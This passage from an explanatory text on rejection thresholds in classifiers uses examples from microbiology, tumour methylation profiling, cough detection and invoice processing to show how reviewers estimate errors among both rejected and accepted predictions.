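How much a rejection matters depends on what happens next. In Hong Kong, the laboratory would wait for the culture result, as it does without a model. At a 20% rejection rate, that would have affected about five samples a day. Roughly 78% of the rejected predictions were right, but rejecting them would have lost only the day that the model could have saved. At Basware, staff must spend time on every rejected invoice.

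Pathologists in Heidelberg treat the 0.9 threshold more flexibly. If a sample contains few tumour cells, they may accept a lower score as evidence. If it contains many, they would probably accept a score down to 0.84 unless other evidence strongly contradicted it. They generally disregard scores below 0.5. For scores in between, they look for other evidence, such as a mutation typical of the suggested tumour. They may also discuss another biopsy or rerun the data when a new version of the classifier appears.

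*Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas* (2022) supports accepting some classifications that score slightly below the 0.9 threshold, which it compares to the expiry date on a carton of milk that is usually still good a little later. But if a hospital accepts some tumours at 0.85, the error rate measured at 0.9 no longer describes the results its doctors use, so the hospital needs to count the errors among those tumours too.

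Retrospective studies often have to assume what a reviewer would do. Yu and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correct 80% of the rejected errors, which would reduce the total from 222 to about 157. Random rejection with the same correction rate would leave about 180. No clinicians reviewed the cases, and the calculation assumes that they would not change any of the 154 rejected predictions that were correct. If they wrongly changed 42% of those, they would introduce as many errors as they removed.

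### Errors among accepted answers

People who review only the rejected cases learn how often those predictions were wrong, but not how many errors the system accepted, so they can't calculate selective risk or the share of all errors that were rejected. With the cough detector, reviewers of the rejected half would have found 96% of the predictions right. They might have concluded that the detector was excellent and the threshold too strict, even though about 40% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

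Some checks on accepted cases take little effort. For every batch, the Heidelberg pathologists compare the sex predicted from the DNA with the patient's record, look for noisy data, and check for contamination between samples, which they found in about one case in 300. They also compare each result with the expected diagnosis and generally repeat the analysis from the original tissue if the result is surprising. In routine work, Capper and colleagues had not found a technical classification error with a score above the threshold. But a wrong result that agrees with the expected diagnosis would pass these checks.

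Comparing a classifier's results with existing diagnoses is a limited test of its accuracy, because someone has to decide which is wrong when they disagree, and both could be wrong even when they agree. *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours* (2019) sorts the results with scores of at least 0.84 by whether they confirmed, refined or replaced the pathologist's diagnosis, and has further categories for misleading and inconclusive results.

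A random check of accepted answers gives a direct estimate of selective risk. In the Hong Kong test, checking 5% of the accepted predictions would have required about 119 resistance tests in four months. At the measured error rate of 2.2%, the laboratory would expect to find two or three errors. If new strains raised the rate to 20%, the laboratory would expect to find about 24, even if the rejection rate had not changed.
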